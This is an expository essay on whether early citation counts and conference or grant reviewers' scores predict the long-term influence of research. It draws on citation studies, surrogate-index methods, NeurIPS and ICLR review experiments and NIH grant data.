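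It is still hard to learn from such cases when to trust a theory, because similar choices can turn out differently. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune after Urbain Le Verrier worked out that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, so astronomers looked for another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Nielsen says that nobody could have known in advance whether looking for a planet or changing the theory would work, and that a scientific community has to try both.

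Nielsen also warns that these stories suffer from selection bias. In the 1990s, physicists noticed that the Pioneer spacecraft were not quite where they should have been, which might have meant that general relativity was wrong. The accepted explanation is that the spacecraft gave off slightly more heat in one direction. Nielsen thinks nearly all such anomalies have ordinary explanations like this one, and historians have little reason to write about them.

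Most research choices can be judged much sooner than the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus. A chemist deciding whether to develop a new catalyst will usually know within a few years whether it works and whether other chemists want it. The historical cases are better evidence about large bets on fundamental theories, where nobody lives long enough to see many outcomes. Patel and Nielsen's advice to keep rival research programmes alive makes sense for those bets partly because it requires less taste from any one person, although someone still has to decide which programmes to fund.

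### Late recognition and late value

People sometimes overlook work they could have used immediately. Other work has little use until another field or tool appears. Both cases produce a high B, but early judges made a mistake only in the first case.

Two of the papers that Glänzel and Garfield describe illustrate the difference. In 1980 a urologist published an article in German on the design of a temporary tube for keeping the urethra open. It received two citations before 1990, then became well known. Patients presumably needed the device all along, so this looks like late recognition. Another paper from 1980 explained why the semiconductor gallium nitride gives off yellow light. It received two citations before 1992, then 20 to 30 a year from 1996, after the material had become a popular research topic. A physicist who ignored the paper in 1980 had not necessarily misjudged it.

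Many of the most extreme sleeping beauties seem to have gained much of their value long after publication. Pearson's method became much more useful once computers could apply it to large datasets. Van Raan describes a 1994 paper on flat sheets of silicon atoms that attracted little interest for almost 15 years, until physicists were studying graphene, a similar sheet of carbon. The large share of citations from other fields also suggests that the value came late, but it doesn't prove it, because researchers in those fields could sometimes have used the work decades earlier but didn't read the journal it appeared in.

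A combination of familiar papers can also become valuable late. Zhao and colleagues found 1,196 pairs of papers that authors rarely cited together for at least ten years and then began to cite together often. Most of these papers had not been neglected individually, since only 128 of the 1,267 different papers in the pairs were sleeping beauties.

How long recognition takes also depends on the audience. Ke (2018), in *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, studied 919,000 papers cited in US patents. The papers inventors were slowest to pick up were mostly different from those scientists were slowest to pick up. Someone judging research by its scientific influence would therefore disagree with someone judging it by its practical use about which papers early judges had missed.

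To tell whether work was recognized late or only became valuable late, we have to ask what an informed person could have done with it at the time, and the answer isn't always clear. Botanists rediscovered Mendel's rules in 1900 through breeding experiments much like his, which suggests that others could have used his results sooner. But Stent points out that biologists had by then discovered chromosomes and become used to statistics, which made the rules easier to accept.

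A learner who assumes that early readers misjudged every sleeping beauty will draw the wrong lesson from papers that became valuable later. The gallium nitride paper became important partly because other people found ways to make bright blue lights from the material, and a reader in 1980 could not have known that they would succeed. Some researchers did bet on gallium nitride, including Isamu Akasaki, who began working on it in the 1970s and shared a Nobel Prize in 2014 for the resulting blue lights. Many other laboratories bet on zinc selenide, which also looked promising but never became a practical alternative.

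## How well early citations predict long-term influence

Late recognition is rare, so early citations might still predict the long-term influence of most papers well. If they do, a researcher could learn from a project after two or three years instead of thirty. Medical researchers and economists often face the same delay, and they have worked out when a short-term measure can safely replace a long-term one.

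### When a short-term measure can replace a long-term one

Doctors testing a cancer drug want to know whether it prolongs life, but they may have to wait years to find out. In the meantime they measure tumour size. A short-term outcome used in this way is called a surrogate. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid only if, once we know its value, knowing which treatment a patient received should not help us predict the long-term outcome any better. Among patients whose tumours shrank by the same amount, those who took the drug should live as long as those who didn't. If the drug also damages the heart, those who took it will die sooner, and tumour size will make the drug look better than it is.

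A strong correlation is not enough to satisfy this criterion. A drug could shrink tumours and still shorten lives, even if patients with smaller tumours live longer in both groups.

One surrogate rarely captures everything that matters. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, a paper that first circulated in 2019, combine several short-term outcomes into a single prediction:

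surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

The surrogate index is the expected long-term outcome Y, given the short-term measures S and people's pre-treatment characteristics X. Researchers estimate this relationship from an older dataset that records both S and Y, then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment and compare the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older school records, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 point higher. The estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or 4 percentage points.

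The method requires an experiment free of confounding, which random assignment ensures, and two further assumptions. The first is surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of short-term measures. Smaller classes would violate it if they also taught children persistence, which raised their later earnings without showing up in test scores. The second is comparability, which means that the short-term measures predict the long-term outcome the same way in the old and new data. Hung and Chen (2026) point out in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* that the standard method fails when there are unrecorded confounders.

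Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. Four places had run it as an experiment and followed people for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from one of them, Riverside, and tried to recover them using data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Outcomes from the first six quarters brought their estimate close to the programme's actual effect on average employment over the nine years. The standard errors were also 35% smaller, which would otherwise require a sample about 2.4 times as large. A surrogate can be more precise than the real outcome because it leaves out the chance events of later years, such as a local factory closing. So a good proxy would help a learner with noise as well as delay.

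However, the economists could check surrogacy only because they had the nine years of results. Athey and colleagues note that the assumption cannot be tested when the experiment has no long-term outcomes and the older data don't record who received the treatment. They therefore propose building a library of surrogates that have already matched long-term results in several studies.

In research, the "treatment" is the choice of what to work on, the surrogate is a paper's early citations, and the long-term outcome is its eventual influence. Surrogacy then requires that papers with the same early citations have the same expected influence, whatever kind of research they report. Most citation studies test whether early and late counts are correlated across all papers, which is a weaker condition.

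### How closely early citations track later ones

In the longest large record, Jian Wang followed every paper published in 1980 in the Web of Science database for 31 years. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman, 2015) reports that the Spearman correlation between the papers' early citation ranking and their final one was 0.266 in year 1 and 0.756 in year 3. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

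These figures are easier to interpret by comparing pairs of papers. If the two sets of ranks are related as they would be under a bivariate normal distribution, and we ignore ties, the paper that is ahead in year 1 will finish ahead about 59% of the time. For the paper that is ahead in year 3, this rises to about 78%.

Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Wang (2013), in *How to improve the prediction based on citation impact percentiles*, ranked 475,391 of the same papers by citations against others in their fields. A paper's position in year 1 explained 9% of the variance in its position in year 31, and its position in year 2 explained 35%. Adding the journal's average citation rate and the numbers of authors, references and pages raised these figures to 25% and 43%. By about the fourth year, the extra information no longer helped.

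Some of those additions would make poor feedback for anyone trying to improve. Researchers who knew that longer reference lists raised their predicted influence could simply add references. Stegehuis and colleagues therefore left out such measures. They also left out authors' past success, because a prediction based on it would favour people who had already done well.

Early citations appear to predict later citations better over a shorter period. Abramo, D'Angelo and Felici (2019), in *Predicting publication long-term impact through a combination of early citations*, studied 123,128 publications by Italian scientists from 2004 to 2006 and tried to predict their citations after nine years. In chemical engineering, early citations and the journal's citation rate explained 16% of the variance at the end of the publication year, 45% a year later, 67% after two years and 81% after three. The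 three-year figure averaged about 80% across 170 subject categories. They concluded that three years of citations are enough for acceptable accuracy.

Bornmann and his co-authors took nearly the opposite view in *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013), writing that there is no reason to assume that citations from the first three to five years predict long-term impact. Much of the disagreement comes from how far ahead each group was trying to predict, since three years is a third of nine years but only a tenth of 31. The final count also includes the early citations, so some of the correlation between the two counts is automatic, and this effect is larger when the counts are taken closer together.

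A good average fit can also hide large errors for individual papers. With three years of citation data, the median error in the Italian study was 40% of a paper's actual nine-year citation count. Many of these errors cancel out in a comparison of two universities with thousands of papers each, but they are too large for someone trying to learn whether one particular project was a good idea.

Stegehuis and colleagues predicted a range of citation counts for each paper instead of a single number. For 56,207 physics papers from 1984, they used the journal's citation rate and the paper's citations by the end of 1985 to predict how many more citations it would receive by the end of 2013. Papers that were identical on both measures often ended up with very different totals. The two measures also affected the upper end of the predicted range less than the middle, so they were least informative about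 which papers would become exceptionally highly cited.

The same study shows how citation counts from different years can fail to be comparable. A model fitted to physics papers from 1990 should place half of all papers below its predicted median, but it placed only about 43% of papers from 2000 there, because reference lists had grown longer and the average paper was receiving more citations. Dividing every count by the average for its year solved the problem. Once noticed, a uniform rise in citations is much easier to correct than a change in which kinds of work get cited early would be.

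### Papers with few citations and fields with slow ones

Prediction is worst for papers that start with few citations. Abramo and colleagues divided the papers that had been cited within three years into four equal groups. The early data explained 74% of the variance in nine-year counts in the most cited group, but only 10% to 15% in the other three. The remaining 14% of papers had no citations after three years, and the journal's citation rate was almost useless for predicting their later counts.

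One reason is that small counts depend heavily on chance. Suppose citations arrive at random, at a steady rate that reflects how useful a paper is. A paper that should attract two citations in three years will receive none about 14% of the time, and a paper that should attract four will receive two or fewer about 24% of the time. The two papers are therefore easy to confuse, even though one is twice as useful. For a paper that should attract fifty, chance typically moves the count by only about 14%. The comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because papers in the lower groups have nearly the same early counts, so a statistical model has little variation to predict from.

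Citation rankings also settle more slowly in some fields than in others. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo, 2011) followed 37,430 Italian publications, all from 2001, until the end of 2008. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the papers' citation ranking at the end of each year and their final ranking.

| Subject | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
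|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy and astrophysics | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Biochemistry and molecular biology | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Physical chemistry | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Electrical and electronic engineering | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Applied mathematics | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Mathematics needs a longer window for two reasons. Mathematicians cite few papers, mainly those whose results they actually use, so the counts are small and noisy. They also take longer to use a result. Among papers cited at least once by 2008, only 65% in mathematics had received their first citation by the end of 2003, compared with 86% in physics. Citations in biology, chemistry and physics peaked two years after publication, but in mathematics they were still rising when the study ended. The mathematics ranking would therefore probably have kept changing, and the correlations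 in the bottom row may be too high.

### Papers with the most citations in the end

Long-term influence is easier to predict for papers with many early citations, but harder for those that eventually become highly cited. Bornmann and his co-authors report that Jian Wang found lower correlations among highly cited papers. This is consistent with the Italian results because most papers with very high early citation counts continue to do well, but the papers that end up most cited also include some whose early counts were ordinary.

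Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, show how large that second group can be. They traced 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s for 50 years and sorted them into four classes by the shape of their citation curves. Papers in the fastest class received more than half of their citations within two years, while the 374 papers in the slowest class received about 7% of theirs. Yet the classes had similar numbers of citations at the two-year mark, so nobody could have used those counts to tell them apart.

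About 60% of the slowest class, or roughly 224 papers, finished in the top tenth of the sample. They made up nearly half of the top tenth, although the class was only 8% of the sample. Slow papers ranked so high because the same number of early citations was a smaller share of their eventual total. For example, ten citations after two years imply a total of about 143 if they are 7% of the total, but only 20 if they are 50%. The study included only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years, so the slow papers were not neglected.

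Someone learning to choose outstanding problems needs good feedback on these papers. Early citation counts are much less useful for that than for learning to avoid projects that hardly anyone will notice.

### A model of how a paper collects citations

A better model might extract more from the early years than a simple count does. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed one in which the chance that a paper receives a new citation at time t is proportional to three things multiplied together:

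chance of a new citation ∝ η × c(t) × P(t)

The model includes c(t), the number of citations the paper already has, because researchers are more likely to come across a paper that others cite. The ageing term P(t) rises after publication, then declines slowly as newer work absorbs the paper's ideas. The fitness η covers all other reasons the research community responds to the paper, without identifying them.

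Solving this gives the total number of citations by time t:

c(t) = m × [exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)) − 1]

Here m is the average number of references in a paper, which the physicists set at 30. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1 as time passes. Each paper has its own values of λ, μ and σ. The relative fitness λ is η rescaled to allow for the growth of the literature, μ determines how soon the citations come, and σ determines how widely they are spread over time. After a very long time Φ reaches 1, so μ and σ drop out and lifetime citations depend only on λ:

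lifetime citations = m × (exp(λ) − 1)

A paper with λ = 1 will collect 30 × (2.718 − 1), or about 52 citations. A paper with λ = 2 will collect 30 × (7.389 − 1), or about 192. Doubling the fitness almost quadruples the total, because citations attract more citations.

Now suppose that the weaker paper is quick, with exp(μ) equal to 3 years, and the stronger one is slow, with exp(μ) equal to 10 years. With σ = 1 for both, the formula gives these totals:

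| | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick paper, λ = 1 | 12 | 30 | 43 | 52 |
| Slow paper, λ = 2 | 3 | 19 | 52 | 192 |

The slow paper moves ahead only in its ninth year, so anyone who compared the two earlier would prefer the wrong one, unless the early citations were enough to estimate λ and μ separately.

The physicists tried this with physics papers from the 1960s. They fitted the model to the first five years of each paper's citations and calculated a range for its total at 30 years. The true total fell inside the range for 93.5% of papers. That percentage alone doesn't show that the predictions were precise, because a sufficiently wide range will contain almost any total. They also acknowledged that the model can't predict a late surge in citations, such as the one older superconductivity papers received after the discovery of high-temperature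 superconductors in the 1980s.

Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and found that the model did worse than using the short-term count as the prediction. (This is Jian Wang, who studied the papers from 1980, not Dashun Wang, who proposed the model.) The fitting procedure gave unreasonable values of λ, above 10, for 14.75% of papers. By the lifetime formula, a λ of 10 means more than 660,000 citations. Guo and Suo (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, separately objected to the derivation of the lifetime formula.

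The reply, *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), attributed the enormous errors to overfitting. Five years of citations may not be enough to determine three unknowns. If a paper's count is still accelerating, a modest final total and an immense one can fit the data about equally well. Statisticians usually handle this with regularisation, which penalises extreme values unless the data strongly support them. The reply also maintained that the model outperforms the short-term count with or without this correction.

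Reia and Fontanari later ran a similar comparison with ten years of data per paper. For the fastest class, assuming that a paper would never be cited again gave the best predictions. The model beat this simple count for the other three classes, but its average error for the slowest was still about 40%. Even a decade of citations therefore leaves much uncertainty about the papers that matter most.

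### Why novel work breaks the surrogate assumption

Some of these errors may be bias rather than noise, because early citations may consistently undervalue some kinds of research. For example, Dashun Wang and colleagues write that discoveries departing from the prevailing view have little early impact because the community takes longer to appreciate them.

In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan compared early and long-run citations to research articles published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant areas. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the top 1% by citations in the long run, but less likely to be top cited in the first few years. Their citations came from a wider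 range of fields, including fields far from their own. Their citation counts also varied more, which made novel work riskier.

This violates surrogacy, because a paper's novelty helps predict its long-term influence even when its early citations are known. Suppose conventional papers average 10 citations after three years and 40 over their lifetimes, while novel papers average 6 after three years and 48 over their lifetimes. A funder uses an index built from older papers, nearly all of them conventional, so the index multiplies early citations by four. It predicts 40 lifetime citations for a conventional paper and 24 for a novel one. The funder will conclude that conventional work has much more influence, when it has less.

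Early citations could still correlate strongly with late ones in this example. If 95% of papers are conventional, the correlation across all papers mostly reflects conventional papers. High correlations like those in the Italian study are therefore weak evidence that early citations can guide a choice between conventional and novel projects.

The funder could correct the index by using a multiplier of eight for novel papers, but would need long-term results for earlier novel papers to find that number. It would also have to assume that today's novel papers will gain citations at the same pace as the earlier ones. Citations from other fields might be an additional surrogate, although they probably arrive late as well.

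Who cites a paper early may matter too. Singh, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Impact of Early Citers on Long-Term Scientific Impact*, examined about 950,000 computer science papers that had at least one citation within two years. Among papers cited early by very productive authors, the more productive those authors were, the fewer citations the paper tended to receive in the long run. Singh and colleagues suggest that later researchers cite the famous author's paper instead of the original. In one pair they chose as an illustration, both papers had 13 early citations, but the one with less prominent citers later received 79 more and the other 34. Another possible explanation is that famous authors work on topics that go out of fashion sooner. Under either explanation, two papers with equal early counts can have different prospects.

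### Do long-run citations measure lasting value?

So far the target has been the number of citations a paper eventually receives, but a researcher presumably wants to do valuable work, and citation counts can be a poor measure of value. A paper may collect hundreds of citations because it is a convenient reference for a background fact. An important result may also become so familiar that people stop citing it, as with Newton's work on calculus.

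Human readers judged that the earlier work had a meaningful impact on the citing paper in only 33% of the 1,783 citations used in *Crystal* (Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026). *Crystal* is a method that asks a language model to rank all of a paper's references by how much they mattered to it. With GPT-5.1, it agreed with the human labels 78.6% of the time, while always answering "no meaningful impact" would have been right 67.1% of the time.

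Test-of-time awards offer a partial check on citations. Many computer science conferences give them to papers that still seem important a decade or more after publication. Collison and colleagues applied their method to about 46,400 citations of papers from the 1996 and 2000 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and found that its estimates of impact aligned closely with the awards. This suggests that citations contain information about lasting value, at least after the important ones are separated from the passing mentions. To tell whether that separation adds anything, we would need to know whether the method's estimates also distinguish award winners from other papers with the same number of citations.

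Awards depend partly on citations. Committee members know which papers are famous, and if they start from a list of the most cited papers, the winners will have many citations. Committees are also unlikely to consider a valuable paper that everyone has forgotten. A stronger test would be to ask experts to judge a random sample of old papers without seeing the citation counts, although they would still recognise the famous ones.

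If citations measure a paper's value imperfectly, early citations predict value even less well than they predict final citations. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between final citations and value is 0.6, and that early citations are related to value only through final citations. The correlation between year 3 citations and value would then be about 0.76 × 0.6, or 0.45. For year 1 citations, it would be about 0.16.

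## How well reviewers' scores predict influence

Citations take two or three years to become informative, but conference reviewers usually judge a paper within a few months. If their scores predicted later influence well, a researcher could get useful feedback on several projects in the time citations take to accumulate for one. Much of the evidence comes from machine learning, where some conferences publish the scores of every submission and one has run two experiments in which two committees reviewed the same papers.

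### Two committees for the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and sent about 10% of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. They accepted the same 22 papers and rejected the same 101. If both committees had accepted papers at random, at the conference's usual rate, they would have disagreed on about 36%.

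Each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees reject most submissions, so two of them can agree on many rejections while disagreeing considerably about which papers are best.

The 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with 35% expected by chance, and that a different committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The committees agreed on only three papers for an oral or spotlight presentation, the conference's highest honours, so a more selective conference would probably be more arbitrary.

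To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each score from 2014 into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + harshness of this reviewer + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. About half of the variance that remained after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers was opinion that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

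Averaging several reviewers' scores should cancel much of this. Under the model, the mean scores of two three-reviewer committees should correlate at 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27 ÷ 3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Perhaps reviewers on the same committee influence one another when they discuss a paper, and so agree with each other more than they would with outsiders.

Agreement is also weak at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes reviewers' scores even for rejected papers. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) found that in 2023, two reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at 0.24 when their confidence was low and 0.49 when it was at its highest. Only 10% of reviewers were that confident.

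Even if reviewers agreed perfectly, their scores could be wrong. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that accepted papers based on the length of their reference lists would always agree. We need later evidence about the papers to learn whether reviewers recognise good work.

### The 2014 papers seven years later

Cortes and Lawrence used citations to measure influence, despite their limits as a measure of value. They took the logarithm of each paper's citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. At that correlation, the higher-scoring of two accepted papers would receive more citations about 52% of the time.

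Reviewers also rated whether the paper might have a major impact and how confident they were. The impact score correlated with citations at 0.16, and the confidence score had the highest correlation, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use. Reviewers may also be more confident about popular topics, where more people could cite the paper.

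Reviewers had instructions to judge impact separately from quality, so a sound paper that few people would build on could properly receive a high quality score. A low correlation between quality scores and influence is therefore weaker evidence of poor reviewing than it seems. But the conference chose papers mainly by quality score, so the low correlation still matters to anyone who treats acceptance as a sign of future influence.

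Cortes and Lawrence also searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680 of them, most of which had appeared at other conferences or in journals. For those 680, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. But reviewers also rejected one paper that received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

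### Why the correlation shrinks among accepted papers

A similar pattern appeared at ICLR in 2020. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, found a rank correlation of 0.46 between reviewers' scores and citation rates across all submissions. The correlation was only 0.17 among papers accepted as posters, the ordinary form of acceptance, and 0.22 among rejected and withdrawn papers. It was close to zero for the 155 papers selected for spotlights and talks, although those groups are too small to show much.

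Tran and colleagues attribute most of the overall correlation to exposure. On this reading, high scores are partly a cause of later citations, because they get papers into the conference, where more people see them.

The other possible explanation is restriction of range. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, so the differences in their scores are small compared with everything else that affects citations. The correlation among accepted papers will be lower than across all submissions, even if reviewers judge every paper equally well and acceptance has no effect on citations.

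We can estimate the size of this effect. If scores follow a normal distribution and a conference accepts the top quarter, the standard deviation of scores among accepted papers is about half of that among all submissions. The usual correction is

r for all submissions = r × u ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among accepted papers and u is the standard deviation among all submissions divided by the standard deviation among accepted ones. NeurIPS accepted 414 of 1,678 submissions in 2014, so u is about 2, and a correlation of 0.05 becomes about 0.10. Allowing for sampling error, the corrected figure could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3.

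Noise in reviewers' scores explains little of why they predict citations so weakly. If the average scores of two committees correlate at 0.55, we would expect an unlimited number of reviewers per paper to raise the correlation between scores and citations only from 0.10 to about 0.13 (0.10 divided by the square root of 0.55). More reviewers would therefore make decisions more consistent but would hardly improve the forecast of citations.

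The rejected papers need a smaller correction, because the lower three quarters of a normal distribution have about 73% of the full distribution's standard deviation. Their correlation rises from 0.22 to about 0.30. Reviewers still seem to have been better at ranking weak papers than strong ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than the original figures suggest. If the corrected correlations were really equal, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in twelve.

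The same formula helps to distinguish the two interpretations of the ICLR results. If the correlation of 0.46 were entirely due to reviewers' judgment, restriction of range alone would reduce it to about 0.25 among accepted papers and about 0.35 among rejected ones. The correlation of 0.17 among posters is not far from the expected 0.25, especially as posters exclude the highest-scoring papers and so have an even narrower range of scores. But the correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers is well below 0.35, so something else must separate accepted papers from rejected ones.

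Exposure is an obvious possible explanation for the citation gap between accepted and rejected papers, and prestige may be another. Tran and colleagues found that area chairs, who make the decisions, favoured papers from the ten highest-ranked universities over papers with the same scores from elsewhere, an advantage equivalent to 0.15 points on the average score. If prestige also brings these papers extra citations, it would widen the gap.

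The ICLR result also covers a very short period. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020), a shorter version of the study, dates the citations to July 2020, less than a year after the reviews. Tran and colleagues report that the correlation fell from 0.58 for papers from 2017 to 0.47 for those from 2020, and interpret this as a sign that reviewing was getting worse. But the 2017 papers had three more years to collect citations, which would make their counts less noisy and could also explain the decline.

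### What recent conferences add

Later studies cover many more papers. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with monthly citation rates for 4,920 papers accepted by ICLR and 7,801 accepted by NeurIPS. The correlations were small but positive in every year. With this many papers, even the NeurIPS correlations of 0.09 to 0.10 are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the result from 2014 is compatible with a true correlation of that size.

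*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) reports much higher correlations for papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The table compares them with the earlier results.

| Study | Papers | Time before counting citations | All | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and Lawrence | NeurIPS 2014 | 7 years | – | 0.05 | 0.22 |
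| Tran and colleagues | ICLR 2020 | Under 1 year | 0.46 | 0.17 (posters) | 0.22 |
| Hoepner and colleagues | ICLR 2018–2023 | At least 1 year | – | 0.15 | – |
| Hoepner and colleagues | NeurIPS 2021–2023 | At least 1 year | – | 0.09 to 0.10 | – |
| Huang and Zhou | ICLR 2025, 126 papers | 17 months | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Some of the difference arises because Huang and Zhou took equal numbers of papers from most score levels, so their sample has far more excellent and terrible papers than a conference normally receives. Their reliability figures imply that scores in the full sample were about 1.9 times as spread out as those of ICLR submissions in general. If the same is true of the 126 papers with citation data, the correlation of 0.57 would fall to about 0.35 at an ordinary conference.

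The correlation between reviewers' scores and influence is nearly the same for accepted and rejected papers, so the results don't support the idea that reviewers judge weak papers better than strong ones. However, the comparison included only 74 accepted and 34 rejected papers.

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, found the opposite, with a correlation of 0.18 among the 1,000 most cited accepted papers and 0.49 among the 1,000 most cited papers that were first rejected and later published. This result deserves less weight because choosing papers by their citations distorts the correlation. The 0.49 is also hard to reconcile with the reviewers' average scores, which were 5.3 for the most cited tenth of the rejected papers and 5.1 for the least cited tenth.

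Reviewers' scores may be least informative about work that changes a field's direction. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) studied 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and measured how much the work after each paper differed from the work before it. Reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with this measure, and accepted papers did not rank detectably higher on it than rejected ones. The measure is imperfect. It counts only citations between ICLR papers, and it places an influential paper on generating images with differential equations in the lowest third. But it identified highly cited papers fairly well, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the lack of correlation.

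Some funders give reviewers a "golden ticket", which lets one person rescue a proposal, in the hope that a single enthusiastic reviewer will spot unusual work that a committee's average misses. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) tests this idea on papers that ICLR rejected and favours choosing those with the next-best average scores instead.

Reviewers' decisions also predict later citations less well than early citations do. In *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024) found that publication at a leading computational linguistics conference usually had a correlation of around 0.1 with later citations, while citations in the year after publication had a correlation of 0.85 with citations two years later.

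### The dispute over medical research grants

Grant review is closer than conference review to choosing a research direction, because grant reviewers judge a plan rather than a finished paper with its results. The largest body of evidence on grant reviewers comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels rank applications on a percentile scale with 0 as the best score.

In 2015 two economists analysed more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared only funded grants, because money helps a project succeed whatever its merits. A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers among the most cited 1% of their year. These figures are adjusted for the field, the year, and the applicant's publications, career and university. Without the adjustment for the applicant's record,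 the difference in citations was about 20%, so the panels were not just rewarding past success.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variance in productivity. If the NIH had funded the better-scored half of these grants, a grant from the more productive half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

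The two results are compatible because the economists measured how much the average changes with the score, while Fang and colleagues measured how well the score predicts an individual grant's outcome. Grants in the larger dataset received 291 citations on average, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference in the average is about 43 citations. Dividing 43 by 574 gives a correlation of roughly 0.075, and squaring that gives about 0.6% of the variance, so the 15% difference is nearly the same finding as a score that explains about 1% of the variance.

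The average matters most to a funder, so an agency that awards thousands of grants will gain from a 15% difference even though it cannot predict which grants will succeed. A learner who sees only a few outcomes gets almost nothing from that difference. At the 5% significance level and 80% power used in the earlier example about success rates, detecting a difference of 43 citations would take about 2,800 grants at each of two scores one standard deviation apart.

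Restriction of range affects this dispute too. Even the economists' dataset leaves out most applications, because the NIH rejected them. If the same relationship held across all percentiles, the correlation would be about 0.2 instead of 0.075. Nobody can check this directly, since most of the rejected projects either never happened or went ahead with less money.

Unlike the 2014 conference results, both NIH analyses found that scores were most informative among the very best applications. Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, while differences between scores from 3 to 20 predicted little. Grant panels may therefore recognise a few exceptional proposals, although they cannot rank the many good ones below them.

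Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and let a lottery choose among them. This would save a lot of effort, but the economists' results suggest that the funded work would receive somewhat fewer citations, particularly when the best-scored proposals lost the lottery.

### What a learner could take from the scores

Review scores are more useful for screening out weak work than for ranking strong work. This would be true even if reviewers judged all papers equally well, because the difference between a weak paper and a strong one is usually larger than the difference between two strong ones.

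Suppose that scores and citations have a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions, near the middle of the corrected estimates above, and that both follow a normal distribution after suitable rescaling. About 4% of papers in the lowest quarter of scores would then reach the top tenth by citations, compared with about 18% of papers in the highest quarter. Within that highest quarter, the figures are about 14% for the lower half and 21% for the upper half. So a researcher has good reason to change something if their papers repeatedly land in the lowest quarter, but learns very little if their accepted papers score slightly below other accepted papers.

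It is less clear what the researcher should change, because a low score can reflect a poor choice of problem, a weak experiment or confusing writing. Reviewers' comments may help to distinguish these causes, and so may asking colleagues to score a short proposal before the work begins.

A learner who tries to maximise scores will also learn whatever else reviewers reward. Some of this is worth learning, such as clear writing. But if scores are unrelated to whether a paper redirects later research, the learner could become very good at getting papers accepted without getting better at finding new directions.

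## Luck and cumulative advantage in which research succeeds

Reviewers may find a paper's influence hard to predict partly because it depends on what happens after review, such as who comes across the paper first. If early attention brings more attention, two equally good papers can end up with very different citation counts. A researcher who compares them years later may mistake luck for evidence about which problems are good.

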